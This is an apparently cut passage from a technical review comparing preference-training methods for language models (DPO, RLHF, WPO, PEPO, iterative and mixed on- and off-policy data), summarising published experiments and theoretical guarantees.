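| Policy can represent the best policy | equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy can't | two-stage RLHF at least as good | depends on the case |

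When only the policy is limited, two-stage RLHF still learns the correct reward and finds the best policy available to it. DPO has to fit the preferences with the limited policy, and the policy that best fits the pairs may not be the one with the highest reward. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which sampling new pairs during training doesn't help DPO. When only the reward model is limited, DPO does better because it doesn't need one.

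If the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, two-stage RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, but DPO with pairs sampled during training can outperform both. This is consistent with Ackermann and colleagues' argument that a misspecified reward model needs data from the current policy.

DPO has a further disadvantage when data is limited, because even a simple reward can require a complicated policy. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to generate the first token before the rest exists. The best choice of that token depends on how the response is likely to continue under the reference model and what reward that would earn.

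Shi and colleagues quantify this for responses of two tokens, where the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features and there are $n$ labelled pairs. A reward model that uses this sparsity can reduce its squared error to the order of $k\log d/n$, while the error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of the order of $d/n$. With 10,000 features of which 100 matter, the second rate is about 11 times the first, ignoring constants. They cite work in which 4.2% to 7.5% of the features mattered, and at those shares of 10,000 features the ratio is only 1.4 to 2.6. Achieving the better rate also requires a search over which features matter. For the less computationally demanding estimator they analyse, the guarantee is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes where their lower bound for DPO applies.

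Their experiments on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters support the same conclusion. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on the same sets of 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons. When data were scarce, the reward model learned the preferences better than the DPO policy did.

Shi and colleagues cite the Safe-RLHF and APPS results as support for their view that PPO outperforms DPO because a good reward is easier to represent than a good policy. The original experimenters explained the gap partly by distribution shift. Comparing PPO with DPO can't distinguish between these explanations. Changing the starting model for each method, as the original experiments also did, is more informative, though the results then also include the effect of the extra SFT.

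### When the data's source is unknown

Theoretical guarantees for DPO often assume a match. For example, the variant $\chi^2$PO is guaranteed not to overoptimise, but only if the dataset's responses come from the reference model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, drop this assumption. They aim to cover datasets such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including closed ones such as GPT-4.

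The analysis uses the square of the earlier coverage coefficient, written $C^\star$ when it is computed for a chosen target policy. A method whose guarantee depends on $C^\star$ alone only needs data that cover one good policy. The known guarantees for ordinary DPO depend instead on the coefficient's largest value over all policies, because DPO might drift towards any response the data cover poorly.

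For a single prompt, that largest value is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response in the data. In the earlier three-answer example, the rarest response makes up 5% of both the matched and the mismatched data, so the value is 20 for both. It is 6.7 for the equal mixture, where the rarest response makes up 15%. If the target policy is the one that moved moderately towards B, $C^\star$ is 1.9 for the matched data and 5.9 for the mismatched data. In this example, matching the data to the SFT model therefore doesn't improve the standard DPO guarantee, but it considerably improves a guarantee that depends only on $C^\star$.

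Barla and colleagues obtain the second kind of guarantee with PEPO, which trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the dataset. During generation, PEPO puts the policies' probabilities on the same scale and weights each response based on the lowest one. If the data contain little information about a response, the policies are likely to disagree about it, and using the lowest probability keeps that response rare. The method requires no knowledge of where the responses came from.

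The proof covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and the number of pairs it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. Language models have an astronomical number of possible responses, so evidence that PEPO works in practice has to come from experiments. Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured how often a judge preferred their responses to the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions. With a Llama 3.1 8B SFT model as the starting point, PEPO at its best epoch won 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% for $\chi^2$PO and 69.7% for DPO with an added SFT loss. With a Mistral 7B SFT model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%.

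Ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs and then got much worse. Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss didn't select the best checkpoint. The evaluation loss, like the training loss, depends on the model's probabilities for responses that other models wrote, so it can keep improving while the model's own responses get worse.

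## Ways to bring the two datasets closer, and what they cost

A developer whose preference data came from other models can move the SFT model towards the data by training it on responses from the preference set. The developer can instead change the data by sampling new responses, reweighting the existing pairs or dropping some of them. Sampling new responses usually costs the most, because people or a model must label them.

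### SFT on the chosen responses or on both

Rafailov and colleagues recommend running SFT on the chosen responses before DPO when the model that generated the preference data is unavailable. This is meant to make the reference model resemble that model, and it requires one extra SFT run but no new data.

SFT on the chosen responses alone doesn't quite match the model to the source that wrote the preference data. Suppose the source writes answers A and B equally often, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. If the source draws the two responses in each pair independently, a quarter of the pairs contain only A, a quarter contain only B, and half contain one of each. A is then the chosen response in 65% of pairs and the rejected response in 35%. SFT on the chosen responses moves the model towards writing A 65% of the time. SFT on both chosen and rejected responses moves it towards 50%, the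 source's own rate, because together they include everything the source wrote.

The difference carries over into DPO, whose best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and renormalizes. An 80% preference for A corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. At $\beta = 1$, DPO raises the probability of A from 50% to 80% for the source model, and from 65% to 88% for the model fine-tuned on the chosen responses. In the second case, SFT and DPO in effect count the same preferences twice. That may be welcome if A really is better, but the result differs from the one DPO would reach from the source model.

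Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, use both responses in SFT to hide which one each annotator preferred, while treating the prompts and responses as public. SFT on only the chosen responses would reveal these preferences, so they minimise the average of the SFT losses on the two responses, which stays the same if the responses swap places. They argue that SFT before DPO is meant to teach the model the dataset's content and format, and doesn't need to reinforce any preference. Ren and Sutherland arrived at the same kind of SFT as a way to reduce the squeezing effect.

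Jiang and colleagues ran one epoch of SFT on both responses, then one epoch of DPO with random noise that hides the labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the models correctly ranked 59.8% (Pythia 2.8B), 63.6% (Qwen 2.5 3B) and 64.9% (Llama 3.2 3B) of test pairs at the weaker of two privacy settings. Ordinary SFT and DPO reached 62.5%, 64.8% and 66.2%. The gap of 1.2 to 2.7 points combines the effects of the SFT change and the noise. The noise is unlikely to have helped, so SFT on both responses probably lowered ranking accuracy by no more than that. At the stricter setting, GPT-4.1 preferred the private models' answers to the ordinary pipeline's in 40% to 49% of comparisons, though the noise may explain most of the loss here too.

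In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether SFT on the chosen responses makes DPO work better on another model's data. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, which takes images and text, on MMPR, a preference dataset built for a different family of models. One run applied DPO directly, another added an SFT loss on the chosen responses to the DPO loss, and a third ran SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO with the resulting model as the reference.

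Direct DPO converged slowly. With the added SFT loss, training started fast, slowed and then sped up again. Yu and colleagues interpret this as the model adjusting to differences in format before it could learn from the preferences. SFT followed by DPO was the most stable of the three and ended with the lowest loss and the highest accuracy on the preference pairs.

These measure how well the model fits the dataset, and a DPO loss can fall without much change in what the model writes. The ablation reports no scores on downstream tasks. The direct DPO run also used a $\beta$ of 0.001, 500 times smaller than the value that worked best elsewhere in the same work. The ablation is therefore reasonable evidence that SFT makes DPO easier to optimise on mismatched pairs, but weak evidence that it improves the final model.

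### How much SFT to run first

Developers commonly run one or two epochs of SFT before preference training. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, tried up to five epochs on the specialised task of finding security flaws in C and C++ code. They ran SFT on Qwen3-4B with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and kept only prompts for which a judge model had found at least one correct analysis. They formed the DPO pairs by having the SFT model write eight responses to each prompt and the judge sort them into correct and incorrect.

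In the test, the model sees flawed code and its repaired version. An attempt counts only if the model finds the flaw in the first and recognises that it is gone from the second. After DPO, the model trained with five epochs of SFT scored 34.9% higher, in relative terms, than the one trained with a single epoch. ORPO, which combines an SFT loss with a preference term and needs no reference model, gained only 14.5%.

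Some of that improvement came before DPO, because the SFT model itself improved with more epochs. In the final comparison, the SFT model scored 14.95% and DPO raised this to 16.94%.

The longer SFT may have helped simply because a better SFT model produces more usable pairs. A prompt needs at least one correct answer to supply a chosen response. With eight independent attempts per prompt, a model that is right 5% of the time gets at least one correct answer on 34% of prompts, and a model that is right 15% of the time does so on 73%. A closer match probably doesn't explain the benefit. The SFT model wrote the pairs, so if each checkpoint wrote its own, the match was as good after one epoch as after five.

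This may also explain why Ren and Sutherland found that a longer SFT stage made probabilities fall further during DPO. Their pairs came from public datasets, so the extra SFT did not make the rejected responses more typical of the model.

Long SFT was worse for reinforcement learning than for DPO. Li and colleagues ran GRPO from the same checkpoints. Some SFT helped GRPO a lot, but its score was 9.1% lower in relative terms after five epochs of SFT than after three. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts also dropped sharply. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of several responses to one prompt, so it gets no signal when all of them are equally right or wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that too much SFT narrowed the range of answers the model would try. Choosing the SFT checkpoint with the best test score may therefore suit DPO but not GRPO.

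### Sampling new responses

Resampling replaces the preference dataset's responses with the SFT model's own. The developer needs a set of prompts and a labeller. The model generates several responses to each prompt, the labeller scores them, and the developer pairs a better response with a worse one. The prompts can be new. In the Tulu 3 ablation, prompts that hadn't been used in SFT did slightly better than reused ones. Li and colleagues have openly released their pipeline, OpenVul, with code, datasets and models.

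The quality of the labels can matter more than how well the datasets match. Yu and colleagues had the same vision model write 32 responses per prompt for questions about diagrams, charts and visual reasoning, then built preference pairs in two ways. They based one set of pairs on the outcome of each response. For the other, they used a rubric, a checklist that stronger models had written for each prompt, and a judge model gave each response no, half or full credit on every item.

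| Model | Average over three tasks |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 81.14 |
| DPO on pairs selected by outcome | 75.82 |
| DPO on pairs selected by rubric | 82.69 |

Both sets of pairs were matched to the model by construction. DPO still lowered the model's score by more than five points with the cruder labels, and raised it by only a point and a half with the better ones.

Scoring responses with the rubrics took 96 judgements per prompt. The judge scored each response three times, and the median became its final score. A developer can reuse the rubrics for another model but has to generate and score new responses.

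With 32 scored responses, the obvious way to form a pair is to set the best against the worst. Yu and colleagues compared this with other choices on a broader in-house benchmark, always requiring a minimum gap between the two responses' scores. Pairs with the largest gaps gave a benchmark score of 61.01, randomly chosen gaps 60.76 and the smallest gaps 59.96. The 0.25-point advantage over random selection could easily be noise. A bigger difference came from requiring the chosen response to satisfy the essential items on the checklist and the rejected one to fail some of them, since the benchmark score without that rule was 58.36.

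Sampling throughout training takes far more computation than sampling once. Li and colleagues used about 16 GPU-hours for all their SFT and preference optimisation runs and about 384 for GRPO. Their best GRPO model scored 21.08%, against 16.94% for DPO, but its reward was also more detailed than the judgements behind the DPO pairs. With a reward based on the same kind of judgement, GRPO scored about 18.8%, which preserves nearly half of its lead over DPO.

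### Why repeated sampling can beat one large sample

Iterative DPO lies between these extremes. The developer repeatedly samples a batch of pairs from the current policy and trains on it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can need far fewer labels than drawing all the pairs from the SFT model at the start, because each update brings the policy closer to the best one, and pairs from a closer policy are more informative.

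They study policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\varphi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\varphi$ lists some features of a response and $\theta$ gives each feature a weight. The best policy has weights $\theta^\star$, and $r_k$ bounds the distance of the policy's weights from $\theta^\star$ before round $k+1$. At the start this bound is $R$.

Their version of coverage concerns how much the features vary. If the variance of length among the best policy's responses is ten times that among the current policy's, comparisons between the current policy's responses reveal little about length, and the coefficient is at least 10. Write $C(r)$ for the worst coefficient of any policy within distance $r$ of the best one. After a round of DPO on $n$ pairs, the new distance satisfies, with high probability,

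$$r_{k+1}^2 \le \frac{c}{n}\,C(r_k)$$

where $c$ collects the factors that don't depend on coverage, apart from a slowly growing logarithm. A smaller distance means a smaller $C$, which in turn means a smaller distance after the next round.

Kim and colleagues show that $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. The table treats this bound as exact and uses a starting distance of 3 and batches of $n = 100c$ pairs. The numbers are invented for illustration.

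| Round | Distance before | Coverage | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

Five rounds use $500c$ pairs. If they all came from the SFT model, the coverage would stay at 403 and the distance would end at 0.90. Reaching 0.11 that way would take about $31{,}500c$ pairs, or 63 times as many.

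The general result is similar. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, a method restricted to the SFT model's responses needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. Iterative DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$. Poor initial coverage therefore multiplies the number of pairs the restricted method needs for a given precision, but for iterative DPO it multiplies only the number needed to get started.

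But each batch has to be large enough. With $n = 40c$, the first round in the example gives a distance of 3.18, no better than the initial 3, so the later rounds have no improvement to build on. If a policy almost never writes anything worth choosing, repeated sampling won't improve it unless the batches are very large.

The lower bound for a single sample also holds for pairs from another model, with that model's coverage in place of the SFT model's. A single batch would therefore be more useful if it came from a source that covers the best policy better than the SFT model does. This agrees with the earlier three-answer example, in which matched data were the worst choice once the policy had moved far enough. Kim and colleagues extend this idea with a sampler that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to represent every feature well.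 It needs only two rounds and doesn't depend on the SFT model's coverage, but designing the fixed distribution requires a separate calculation over the possible responses to every prompt, which isn't feasible for open-ended text.

The theory assumes that the best policy lies within the family being trained and that every label follows the true preferences. The first assumption fails in Shi and colleagues' case where new pairs don't help DPO. The second fails if an AI labeller's preferences differ from those of the people it stands in for, and the policy then converges on the labeller's preferences. The constant $c$ also includes a factor of about 2,800 even if $\beta R$ is only 1, before accounting for the number of features. Kim and colleagues report that on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO on practical alignment tasks too, but we can't use the formula to work out how many labels a real language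 model needs.

In iterative DPO, Kim and colleagues keep the SFT model as the reference throughout and warn against replacing it with the latest policy. Each round of DPO multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so replacing the reference after each round applies the same reward repeatedly. In the example with answers A and B, one round at $\beta = 1$ raises the probability of A from 50% to 80%. Three rounds with a replaced reference raise it to 98.5%, although people still prefer B in one comparison out of five.

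Yu and colleagues split their pairs into three parts, trained on them one after another, and updated the reference model each time. This scored 61.01, against 59.27 for single-stage DPO. They describe splitting a dataset they had already built, so the gain appears to come from updating the reference rather than from fresh responses. Three rounds may be too few for the repeated reward to do harm, especially at their fairly strong $\beta$ of 0.5.

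### Reweighting the existing pairs

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) keeps the old responses and labels but makes unfamiliar pairs count for less. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

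The argument starts from the simplest weight, $w(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. If we sampled endless pairs from the current policy and kept only those already labeled in the dataset, each pair would appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. Weighting the existing pairs by this product therefore has the same effect.

Whole-response probabilities are far too small and variable to use directly. Zhou and colleagues therefore average over the tokens, and they also allow for how certain the model is at each position:

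$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator sums over the vocabulary and gives the expected probability of a token sampled from the model. If ten tokens are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1 and the denominator is also 0.1, so the ratio is 1 and the response isn't penalised for the model's uncertainty. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the denominator is 0.82, so the likely token gets a ratio of 1.10 and the unlikely one 0.12.

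The training code treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. DPO already calculates the probabilities needed for the weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

Zhou and colleagues tested it on two kinds of data. The first was UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models. The second was a hybrid set with the same prompts. For each prompt, the SFT model wrote five responses, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a sixth and scored all six. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

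| Starting model and data | Before preference training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT, UltraFeedback | 9.5 | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 26.0 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Mistral 7B SFT, hybrid | 9.5 | 37.9 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, hybrid | 26.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

The DPO and WPO figures are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.7. WPO was better in all four settings. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a model grades out of ten, WPO led by only 0.01 and 0.04 on UltraFeedback.

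If WPO works by correcting mismatch, it should help less when the SFT model wrote most of the responses. It did help Llama less on the hybrid data, where the gain was 1.6 points, than on UltraFeedback, where it was 5.6. Mistral gained about the same on both, with 4.1 points on the hybrid data and 3.8 on UltraFeedback.

The derivation also has a problem. To make data from a source $\mu$ behave like data from the policy, the correct weight on a response is $\pi_\theta/\mu$, the ratio that OCRM estimates. WPO leaves out $\mu$, so its simplest weight is a correct importance weight only if the source was equally likely to produce every response. This is easy to miss because the imagined sampling treats the dataset as a list in which each pair appears once. Nearly every pair of long texts does appear only once, but a list from GPT-4 will still contain many more responses of the kind GPT-4 tends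 to write.

In the three-answer example, the policy generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The table shows the simplest weight applied to single responses.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched data | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Mismatched data after weighting | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Matched data | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Matched data after weighting | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.005 |

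Weighting brings the mismatched data much closer to the policy, though C still gets seven times the weight it should. It makes the matched data worse, because likely responses are already common there and weighting favours them further. Zhou and colleagues introduced the denominator because the policy's own samples should get equal weights. The denominator evens out differences in the model's certainty, but it contains no information about where a response came from.

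Averaging over tokens moves the weights further from a true correction. If the typical token has a probability of 0.6 in one 100-token response and 0.3 in another, WPO's average, which omits the denominator, differs by a factor of 2, while the probabilities of the full responses differ by a factor of $2^{100}$. WPO is better understood as a way to discount text that is unlikely under the policy, using little compute. That could be useful for reasons unrelated to distribution shift. For instance, a rejected response loses weight as it becomes less likely, which should limit the squeezing effect.

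The same results allow a rough comparison between reweighting and resampling. Switching DPO from UltraFeedback to the hybrid data added 17.3 points for Mistral and 16.0 for Llama, three to five times what the weights added on UltraFeedback. The hybrid data also had a different labeller and a GPT-4 Turbo response for every prompt, so the better match can't account for the whole gain. But the larger gain from new data is unsurprising, because reweighting can only change the emphasis on existing responses.

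### Dropping pairs that fit badly

Filtering is an extreme form of reweighting, in which every pair gets a weight of 1 or 0. It needs a cut-off and a measure of fit, such as the similarity in style that Krishna and Sahoo used. Training on fewer pairs takes less compute, but the model can't learn anything useful that was in the dropped pairs.

Zhou and colleagues lost some prompts by requiring a chosen response with a score of 5 or 6 and a rejected one at least a point lower. To make their hybrid data, they put those prompts back with their original UltraFeedback pairs, which other models had written. WPO's win rate rose from 45.8% to 48.6% for Llama and from 42.0% to 43.1% for Mistral, although the Mistral gain is within the noise. For prompts without a usable pair from the model being trained, mismatched pairs seem to have been better than none.

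A filter based on the starting model can also go out of date. Li and colleagues tried removing code samples that the SFT model got right or wrong in all eight attempts, since a group of equal rewards gives GRPO no training signal. With the remaining samples in random order, GRPO's score fell from 18.77% to 16.02%. This filter selects for difficulty rather than similarity, but any filter that uses the SFT model's outputs carries the same risk. A problem that the SFT model always got wrong may become useful once the policy starts to solve it occasionally, but the filter will already have removed it.

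## When matched responses train better and when they train worse

The best source of preference pairs for a model can change as the model improves. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared training on a model's own responses with training on responses from other models. Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from other models' responses. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, gained less than half as much from its own responses as from other models'. After one round of training on other models' responses, Zephyr gained more from its own.

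### Two rounds of DPO on three models

Sun and colleagues started from three models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through SFT and RLHF. Zephyr 7B was a version of Mistral 7B that had gone through SFT on UltraChat, a set of conversations. Phi-2 was a pretrained model with 2.7 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues ran SFT on it themselves, also using UltraChat.

Each model then went through two rounds of DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The off-policy pairs used UltraFeedback's own responses. For the on-policy pairs, the model wrote two responses to each prompt at the start of each round. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair.

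The table shows how many points each round added to the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The starting win rates were 24.59% for Llama 3, 8.12% for Zephyr and 5.81% for Phi-2.

| Round and pairs | Llama 3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, on-policy | +9.45 | +5.58 | −1.60 |
| First round, off-policy | +3.14 | +12.65 | +0.16 |
| After an off-policy round, on-policy | +12.84 | +12.51 | −1.05 |
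| After an off-policy round, off-policy | +0.10 | +3.00 | +0.47 |
| After an on-policy round, on-policy | +10.48 | +5.46 | +1.34 |
| After an on-policy round, off-policy | +2.32 | +8.52 | +1.52 |

In every comparison, Llama 3 did better with on-policy pairs and Phi-2 did better with off-policy pairs. But Phi-2's win rate stayed between 4% and 6.5%. With 805 test prompts, a win rate that low has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so several of Phi-2's changes could be noise.

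Zephyr's win rate rose to 33.28% after an off-policy round followed by an on-policy one, but only to 22.22% when the order was reversed. Two on-policy rounds gave the worst result, 19.16%.

The reason may be the length of Zephyr's answers. If a model nearly always writes very short answers, both responses in an on-policy pair will usually be short, and the labeller will have no fuller answer to prefer. Asked to fill the gap in "She was wearing a ____ dress", the SFT model wrote only "Red". After an off-policy round and then an on-policy one, it gave ten words and used them in sample sentences. Its average answer on the benchmark grew from 824 to 1,903 characters after one off-policy round, but only to 1,278 after one on-policy round.

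### Training Zephyr on Llama 3's responses

UltraFeedback's response pairs differ from the pairs Zephyr generates in quality and variety as well as source. To separate the effects of these differences, Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each prompt, labelled the pairs with PairRM and trained Zephyr on them.

| Pairs used to train Zephyr | First round | After an off-policy round |
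|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's | +12.65 | +3.00 |
| Llama 3's | +5.41 | +8.55 |
| Zephyr's own | +5.58 | +12.51 |

In the first round, training Zephyr on Llama 3's pairs worked no better than training it on its own, although Llama 3's pairs were off-policy. Poor quality can't explain this, because GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama 3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen response 58.84% of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that Zephyr needed diverse candidate responses at this stage. Two responses from any single model tend to be alike, while UltraFeedback's pairs come from a pool of models.

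The measure of diversity is rather crude. It averages the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, but that difference also depends on the responses' lengths and on how much DPO has already widened it. The measure stayed near zero for Llama 3's pairs and Zephyr's own pairs, and varied much more for UltraFeedback's pairs.

In the second round, training Zephyr on its own pairs gave a length-adjusted win rate 4 points higher than training it on Llama 3's pairs. This is some evidence that matching itself helps, because both sets paired two responses from a single model, and Llama 3 had the higher benchmark score at that stage. But the advantage disappears without the length adjustment, when the win rates were 36.85% with Zephyr's own pairs and 37.03% with Llama 3's.

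### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues explain these results by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely writes the kind of response that the labeller favours, so it learns little from comparisons of its own samples. Varied responses from other models teach it what the labeller prefers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model already writes good responses fairly often, and it improves more from high-quality responses, including its own, than from more variety.

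According to this account, Llama 3 was in the second stage throughout and Phi-2 was in the first. Zephyr moved from the first to the second during its off-policy round.

To tell which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal distribution of responses, $\pi_G$, that reproduces the labeller's preferences:

$$p^\star(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1\mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

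If the labeller prefers one response to another three times out of four, $\pi_G$ gives the first response three times the probability of the second. The better source of training pairs is then the one whose distribution is closer to $\pi_G$.

Nobody can compute that distance for real text, so Sun and colleagues check how often each source ranks two responses in the same order as the labeller. They compare one response from the policy with one from outside, and assume that each source gives its own response the higher probability. For the policies, this was true in 84% to 97% of comparisons. The policy then agrees with the labeller exactly when the labeller prefers the policy's response, and the outside source agrees when the labeller prefers the outside response. This reduces the test to a simple contest:

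1. Sample two responses from the current policy for each prompt, and take two outside responses to the same prompt.
2. Ask the labeller to compare each of the policy's responses with each outside response, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. Calculate the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win. This is the boundary score.
4. Train on on-policy pairs if the score is above 0.5, and on off-policy pairs if it is below.

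A caption in the paper defines the score as the outside responses' share, but the published values fit the algorithm only if the score is the policy's share. Sun and colleagues ran the test on 2,000 prompts, which took an estimated 3.2% of the compute needed for one epoch of DPO.

Before any DPO, the scores were 0.62 for Llama 3, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2. They correctly predicted which pairs would work better for each model. After a round of off-policy training, Zephyr's score rose to 0.66, and on-policy pairs then worked better for it, as the new score predicted.

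The test gave the wrong result for Zephyr after an on-policy round. Its score of 0.58 favoured on-policy pairs, but off-policy pairs added 8.52 points and on-policy pairs only 5.46. Sun and colleagues blame the quality of Zephyr's responses, which won only 46% of comparisons with UltraFeedback's when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo may have disagreed. The GPT-4 Turbo comparison was also harder if it followed the method used for Llama 3's responses, because Zephyr's responses then had to beat UltraFeedback's chosen response rather than either response in the pair.

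### Does the account hold up?

Comparing the three models provides weak evidence for two stages, because the models differ in size, pretraining and SFT data, and Llama 3 had already been through preference training. Any of these differences could explain why Llama 3 gained more from its own responses.

Zephyr's change between rounds is better evidence, because it compares one model with itself. But the off-policy gain may have dropped from 12.65 to 3.00 points simply because the second off-policy round seems to have reused the pairs from the first, leaving Zephyr less to learn. When the off-policy round followed an on-policy one, the pairs were new to the model, and training on them still added 8.52 points.

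The on-policy gain rose from 5.58 to 12.51 points after an off-policy round but was 5.46 after an on-policy round, so repetition can't explain the increase. Something about the off-policy round made Zephyr's own responses much more useful for training, as the two-stage account predicts.

The boundary algorithm also chose correctly for two other models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B. Their scores were below 0.5 at all six starting points, and off-policy pairs gave the better result each time. Including these six, the algorithm was right in 14 of 15 choices under DPO. Nine of the 15 were for models with win rates below 10%. The two sources never differed by more than 2.4 points in those nine, but the differences were all in the same direction.

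The algorithm's mistake did much more harm with SLiC-HF, another method of training on preference pairs. Llama 3 scored 0.66 after an off-policy round, so the algorithm recommended on-policy pairs. Training on them cut the model's win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%. Sun and colleagues call this model collapse and note that nothing similar happened with DPO. A developer can therefore use the score to choose between sources but still has to check that training stays stable.

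The score also doesn't measure diversity, which is a model's main need in the first stage according to the account, but only whose responses the labeller prefers. Llama 3's responses won 62% of comparisons with UltraFeedback's, so a developer who chose Zephyr's first training pairs by win rate would have picked Llama 3's and got less than half the gain from UltraFeedback's. The score seems to work because it reflects how good the policy already is.

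Models produced all the labels and evaluations. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between stages depends on the labeller, so the same model can be in different stages under different labellers or with different outside responses. A weak labeller could therefore lead researchers to choose pairs that bring the policy closer to the labeller's preferences but not to people's.

### The earlier case for on-policy data

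On-policy data was widely favoured when Sun and colleagues questioned it. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) had tried to explain why online reinforcement learning was important in some experiments while offline or even purely supervised methods were sufficient in others. They compared methods on toy problems and full-scale language models, and favoured those that sample from the policy or explicitly lower the probability of bad responses.

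They describe both kinds of method as "mode-seeking". SFT's loss is high when the model gives an example answer low probability, so the model tends to spread probability over every kind of answer in the data. A mode-seeking objective penalises the model for putting probability on responses that are rare in the target distribution. The policy can therefore drop bad responses quickly and concentrate on a few good ones.

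This explains how a policy can improve quickly once it can produce good responses. In Zephyr's first round, the policy mostly couldn't produce them.

### Mixing the two sources

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, argue that whether on-policy or off-policy pairs work better depends on the task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu 3 8B SFT model with DPO, keeping the number of pairs fixed. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets of pairs.

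On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 had a higher win rate when trained with on-policy pairs than with off-policy pairs for maths prompts (by 5.72 points) and coding prompts (by 7.02). Off-policy pairs gave higher win rates for creative writing (by 2.85) and personal recommendations (by 3.29). Li and Khashabi suggest that on-policy data help most where an answer is objectively right or wrong, and that off-policy data help where people can reasonably prefer different answers.

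That is plausible, but the samples are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts in 16 categories, an average of about 50 per category. A win rate of 27% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 6 points, so none of the four differences is reliable on its own.

Li and Khashabi then drew responses from both sources with equal probability. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for the two models on UltraFeedback and on HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset.

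| Model and dataset | Before DPO | Off-policy | On-policy | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, UltraFeedback | 8.52 | 14.23 | 15.17 | 20.64 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, HelpSteer2 | 8.52 | 14.74 | 15.26 | 21.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | 24.36 | 27.87 | 27.28 | 29.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.36 | 24.81 | 25.09 | 29.12 |

Training on either source alone gave scores within a point of each other, while training on the mixture beat the better of them by 1.5 to nearly 6 points. The earlier coverage argument supports mixing only as protection against relying on the worse source. Since the mixture beat both, the model probably learns different things from the two kinds of response.

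More variety alone didn't have this effect. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, slightly lowered Llama 3.1's win rate, from 26.94% at a temperature of 1 to 26.18% at 3. Prompting the model for different answers lowered the win rate to 21.41%. Both methods made the responses more varied but also worse.

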